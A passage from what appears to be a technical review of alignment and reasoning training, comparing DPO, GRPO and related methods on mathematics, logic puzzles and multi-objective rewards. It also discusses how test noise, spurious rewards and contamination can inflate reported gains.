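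In the tutoring tests, the scores were based less directly on human judgments. Students had rated how much the tutoring helped them understand, and the researchers adjusted GPT-4o's instructions to predict those ratings. GPT-4o predicted the rating correctly on 66% of 80 test samples. It then labelled about 5,000 conversations, which the researchers used to train the scorer. A higher score from this scorer is therefore weak evidence that real students would be more engaged.

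Honesty is harder still to judge from text. A judge can notice that a response claims more than its source supports. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user asks what Real Madrid's president thinks about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head's response speculates about the player's future, while the honesty head's response keeps to the passage. But a judge that sees only the response can't tell whether the model has information that contradicts its answer. The criterion also barely applies to many prompts. GPT-4o declared a tie on honesty in about 47% of Vári-Kakas and colleagues' comparisons for Gemma. They attribute this partly to creative prompts with no factual claims to check.

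Automatic judges are most useful for showing that one set of responses has more of a recognisable quality than another, especially when people and a different family of models agree. They can't show that a model struck the right balance, because the right balance depends on how much each value should count.

### Fixed weights or priorities that depend on context

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that no fixed set of weights on the criteria works in every situation. They consider a single score appropriate only if the criteria are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts, and can legitimately be traded off against each other. Helpfulness and brevity often meet these conditions, but privacy may not, because a more useful answer doesn't make it acceptable to reveal someone's private data.

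Suppose a user asks for a person's address. Answer A gives it and scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for privacy. Answer B declines and scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 1 for privacy. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for privacy, A wins by 0.63 to 0.51. Equal weights make B win, but they would also apply to requests where privacy hardly matters, such as a request for a public library's address. A system with context-dependent priorities would make privacy a requirement in the first case and ignore it in the second.

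Zhou and colleagues want systems to decide which criteria apply, and which of those are strict limits, before comparing responses. They also include asking for clarification, refusing, and referring the matter to a person among the possible actions. Their argument is conceptual, but it is consistent with the finding that a length reward worked better when it depended on correctness. Their argument doesn't rule out training on a single number, because a reward $R(x,y)$ can depend on the prompt in any way. For example, the reward can give no credit for helpfulness when a response violates privacy in one context and apply ordinary weights in another.

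The practical difficulty is deciding which priorities apply. Meta-Aligner, or MEAL, trains a network to choose the weights for each prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, train it partly on targets that they compute from the reward scores $r_k$ of the model's own responses:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=1$, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness gets weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The target gives the most weight to whatever the response already does best, which needn't be what the prompt requires. If the harmlessness scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, adding 2 to all of them leaves the preferences they represent unchanged but makes the weights 0.5 each. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, which may show that varying the weights helps training but doesn't show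 that the network has learned which value should come first.

A system with context-dependent rules may misread the context, and users may learn to describe a request so that a limit doesn't apply. Fixed weights are easier to inspect, and they apply equally to everyone. Strict limits depend on accurate scores, since a privacy judge with many false alarms would block harmless answers however helpful they were. If every response in a group violated a strict limit, GRPO would get no training signal from that group, just as it gets none when every final answer is wrong.

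## Do the gains on logical reasoning hold up in controlled comparisons?

Some of the gains hold up in controlled experiments, but they don't show that sequence-level losses are better than token-level losses. Models usually learn more from responses they have just written than from a fixed set of responses. Training on final answers also carries over to harder problems better than imitating worked solutions does. In an experiment that changed only whether the importance ratio was computed per token or per response, average accuracy changed by 0.3 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and few comparisons use logic puzzles.

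### What a fair test would hold fixed

To show that the unit of training matters, an experiment has to change the unit and keep everything else that affects accuracy the same:

- the base model, since some models improve under almost any training;
- the prompts, and how often the model sees each one;
- the source of the responses, meaning which model wrote them and how long ago;
- the computation, including the time spent writing responses;
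- the tuning effort, so that each method gets the same number of trial settings;
- the test problems, and the number of attempts at each.

Each training run also needs repeating, because two runs with identical settings can end several points apart.

A comparison of offline DPO with online GRPO fails most of these conditions:

| | Offline DPO | Online GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | the starting model or another model | the model in training |
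| Time of writing | before training | throughout training |
| Responses per prompt | usually two | a group, often eight or more |
| Feedback | which response is better | a score for each response |
| Computation | updates on stored pairs | updates plus new responses |
| Credit within a response | shared by all tokens | shared by all tokens |

Only the last row concerns the unit of credit, and it is the same for both methods. If GRPO makes one update per batch, its token ratios also equal 1. A win for GRPO over offline DPO therefore can't show that either unit is better.

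*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. Its method, GAPO, adapts the clipping limit to each prompt, and one experiment compares a version that uses one ratio for the whole response with a version that uses a ratio for each token. The response version scored 17.9% on AIME 2024 and the token version 14.6%, a gap equal to one of the 30 problems. Across all the mathematics tests, they averaged 37.9% and 37.6%. If that average covers AIME 2024 and fewer than ten other tests, the token version must have averaged higher on the others.

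### Fresh responses or a fixed set

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO in its tests, including competitive programming, and gave a small example of how DPO can fail. Suppose there are three possible responses, the first is labeled as better than the second in the data, and the reference model never writes the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response has probability zero. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore fits the data as well as one that always writes the first. PPO avoids this policy because its penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

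*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data. PPO scored up to 2.5 points higher in mathematics and 1.2 points higher on general tasks. But PPO also used new responses that the model generated during training, so its higher scores could be due to the loss, the source of the samples, or both.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did separate them. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a program that checked the final answers. For DPO, they varied only how often the model that wrote the responses was replaced by the latest version. The three test sets were MATH-500, 1,980 held-out problems from NuminaMath, and AMC23, a set of competition problems:

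| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, all responses written beforehand | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, new writer every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, new writer every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, new writer every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, new writer every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

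Training DPO on fresh responses raised its scores by 3 to 5 points with the loss and its unit unchanged. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on every test. An offline method can therefore do worse on reasoning because its responses are stale rather than because of its loss. The model that generates the responses only had to be replaced every 100 updates, so the responses don't have to be perfectly fresh.

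The AMC23 scores alone would be weak evidence because their reported errors range from 4.3 to 7.0 points, but the results are consistent across all three tests. The errors come from 50 attempts at each problem and don't include variation between training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model.

They also tried adding a supervised term on the chosen responses, which had greatly improved Pang and colleagues' results. It didn't help here, because the chosen responses had not become much less likely. In these runs, fresh pairs seem to have prevented much of the displacement that the term is meant to fix.

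Training on chat followed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. However, the model trained only on chat fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH-500, so a gain in judged quality doesn't imply a gain in reasoning. Training on both kinds of task at once gave a MATH-500 score of 57.3%.

### Why fresh responses can help

This advantage is hard to explain in preference training. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward model learned from preference pairs can't contain information that the pairs lacked, and sampling new responses doesn't add any. They call a reward "local" if it is a sum of token log-probabilities, as in DPO, and "global" if a network scores the complete response. They prove that training directly on the pairs and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model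 reach the same optimum, assuming that optimisation is perfect and that local and global rewards can represent the same set of reward functions.

Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises in practice because checking an answer can be simpler than writing one. For the railway answer, spotting a contradiction is simpler than choosing a first word that avoids one. A simple check can be learned from fewer pairs, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well on that check, whereas DPO searches for the policy directly.

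They examined this explanation and its rivals in summarisation experiments with Pythia models. They used DPO's loss for both offline and online training, so the choice of optimiser couldn't explain the results. They present the explanation cautiously, as the one with the least evidence against it.

When a program checks the answers, as in mathematics or puzzles, there is also a simpler explanation. The program labels the model's latest mistakes, which gives online training information that pairs collected beforehand can't contain. Online training with a reward model learned from those pairs receives no new information.

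Training on fresh responses doesn't always produce the largest gains. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares nine recipes, all starting from the same checkpoint, for training a model to answer from a supplied passage even when the passage contradicts what the model learned earlier. DPO produced the largest gains, supervised training on conflicting passages produced moderate ones, and GRPO produced small ones. The paper limits its claim to cases where the starting model rarely writes the desired answer. GRPO can only reinforce responses that appear in its samples, but a preference pair can supply one that the model never samples.

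### Preference pairs made from reasoning

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, tested whether DPO improves reasoning when each pair isolates one faulty step. They started from the 7,473 worked solutions in the GSM8K training set. Each correct step became a chosen response, and the same step with its digits replaced at random became the rejected one. They fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps and then applied DPO:

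| Test | Problems | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 54.7% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 254 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 35.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,172 | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

DPO solved 46 more problems than supervised training on GSM8K, a gain of 3.5 points, and 11 more on AQuA. Lahlou and colleagues also report transfer to a symbolic task, joining the last letters of several words, where accuracy rose from 16.67% before training to 18.67% after DPO. Those scores are consistent with a 150-item test, on which the gain would be three items.

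Whether DPO improved reasoning depended on the kind of error in the rejected steps. When Gemma-2B, a small language model, wrote these steps and the researchers altered the digits, the trained model scored 53.7% on GSM8K, slightly below its score before DPO. Randomly altered digits also teach a model about arithmetic slips rather than global dependencies.

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* compares training on responses with and without step-by-step reasoning before the final answer, while keeping the loss the same. The task is to turn a question into a database query, and a program checks whether the query returns the right records. Ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on their own samples.

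With bare queries, DPO lowered accuracy for six of the ten models, and by 0.2 points on average. With written reasoning, it raised accuracy for all ten, by 2.6 points on average. Before DPO, the supervised models with and without written reasoning differed by only 0.1 points on average. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all ten models.

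In the bare-query condition, the DPO score of the model's own answers kept rising after their accuracy had started to fall. The share of queries that wouldn't run grew from 2.0% to 19.6% in this condition, but fell from 7.6% to 5.1% with written reasoning. Tuning doesn't explain the difference for the model the researchers studied most closely. At three values of $\beta$, its accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.2 points with bare queries and rose by 4.2 to 4.5 points with reasoning.

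GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning for the supervised stage after seeing the correct query, so a stronger model's knowledge might have leaked into the training data. But the benefit remained when a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the reasoning instead. The same response-level loss can therefore fail or succeed on the same questions, depending on whether the text includes the intermediate steps.

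### Knights, knaves and harder puzzles

GSM8K, MATH and AIME mix deduction with arithmetic and recalled facts. PLOT's gains in "logic" were on GSM8K and MATH. Knights-and-knaves puzzles are a purer test of deduction. Every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example puzzle with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, and knaves always lie. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The answer depends on both statements together, which is a global dependency. Adding people makes the puzzle harder without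 changing its rules, and a program can generate as many puzzles as needed.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 such puzzles, rewarding it for format and the final answer. Accuracy on puzzles with eight people rose from 1% to 67%. They also reported relative gains of 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, although this training included no mathematics. These gains show transfer to a different kind of task, but a low starting score makes any relative gain on AIME look large. The experiment shows that rewards for complete answers can produce such gains, but it had no matched token-level comparison.

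Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning at controlled levels of difficulty. Their main question was whether to present easy problems first, which made no consistent difference. They trained models on puzzles with three to six people and tested them on puzzles with seven to ten. They did the same with two kinds of arithmetic word problem. One requires a chain of steps, with up to five in training, and the other combines many quantities at once, with up to ten in training. On the hardest unseen levels, GRPO changed accuracy as follows:

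| Model | Chains of 11–18 steps | 16–19 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 3% → 27% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 44% → 87% | 10% → 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% → 28% | 51% → 59% |

GRPO generally helped on harder knights-and-knaves puzzles too, if the model could already solve some. Supervised training helped less, and it sometimes made models worse on the puzzles and the many-quantity problems. Mordig and colleagues suggest that models learn the structure of particular problems from imitation, while rewards encourage a search that can uncover the rules. But accuracy still fell as the problems grew, so the models hadn't fully learned rules that apply at every size.

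One possible reading of this result is that it favors sequence-level training. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) draws the same contrast, calling supervised fine-tuning "token-level" and GRPO "outcome-level". In its experiments, wrong answers after supervised training contained more three-token fragments that were common in the training data, a sign that the model was reusing familiar phrases.

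But the supervised models imitated solutions from another source, while the GRPO models learned from their own attempts, including wrong ones. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions, which would keep the supervised loss but change the source of the text. If that model did as well as the GRPO models on larger puzzles, the choice of loss would matter little.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO on logic problems that a solver can check. Of about 7,250 problems, the 4-billion-parameter models from both stages solved the same 7,213 at least once. The DPO model solved another 25, and the supervised model another eight. So few problems were left to solve that the test can't show much about whether DPO adds new abilities. DPO mainly made the models more reliable. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of answers that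 were correct and passed verification by 4.6 percentage points.

### Zebra puzzles and unfamiliar wording

ZebraLogic tests a different kind of deduction. Each puzzle gives clues about the owners, pets, drinks and so on in a row of houses. The model has to fill in a grid, and its answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

Language models that score high on familiar puzzles may do much worse, and less consistently, on similar puzzles in a new format. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) trained a pair of linked language models on grid puzzles from a generator. The pair solved 93.2% of 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator, but 64.7% of those in ZebraLogic, which has the same kind of puzzle in different formats and categories. The spread between training seeds (the random starting numbers) was 0.9 points on the generator's puzzles and 6.7 points on ZebraLogic. A comparison of training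 objectives with one seed each could easily show a 6.7-point difference even if the objectives work equally well.

The best results on ZebraLogic don't show which training objective is better either. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) lists a leaderboard record of 91.7% by o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to current models. The paper's own system reached 97.9% by having a 24-billion-parameter language model translate each puzzle into formal constraints for a solver. In that system, the solver keeps the grid consistent, rather than the language model's training.

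### Small tests and lucky runs

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) measured how much scores depend on chance. When a model attempted each problem once, its accuracy on small mathematics tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Averaging 32 attempts at each problem would reduce that to between 1 and 3 points, but it can't correct for a test whose 30 problems are unrepresentative. At 50% accuracy, a test needs about 2,500 problems to reduce the sampling error of a single score to one point.

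When published models were retested under uniform conditions, most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than claimed, while supervised training gave more consistent improvements. This seems to contradict the puzzle experiments, but the supervised models in the retest had learned from long solutions by stronger models, which carry more information than the short solution traces for a synthetic puzzle.

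### Gains from rewards that carry no information

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

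Without clipping, a random reward gives an expected gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which makes the expected gradient nonzero and favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, which is associated with higher accuracy, and training made it do so more often. When clipping was removed, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

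This matters for the dispute over token and response ratios because GSPO and GRPO differ mainly in what they clip. The experiments comparing GRPO with GSPO and CTPO all used Qwen models, though newer ones, so one clipping rule might beat another by more strongly amplifying a habit the model already has. Repeating the comparison with a Llama or OLMo model, and with random rewards as a control, would show how much of the gain comes from the reward.

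*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of the text of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Both explanations could be true, since training could bring out remembered answers as well as useful habits. Mordig and colleagues chose synthetic problems partly to avoid this contamination. New puzzles rule out remembered answers, but a model may still have seen that type of puzzle and standard ways of solving it.

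### Right answers from invalid arguments

A puzzle with two people has four possible answers, so a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right. With eight people, the chance is 1 in 256. Larger puzzles make lucky guesses rare, but a model can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In the example above, a model could write that Zoey sounds dishonest, infer that Oliver must be a knight, and get full marks without testing Oliver's statement.

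*Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) raises this objection to puzzle tests that check only the final answer. It uses its own data set, LogicTree, to score the intermediate steps as well and to check whether a model answers consistently across problems with the same logical structure. A model that had judged Zoey by her tone would probably fail when the same logic appeared in a different story.
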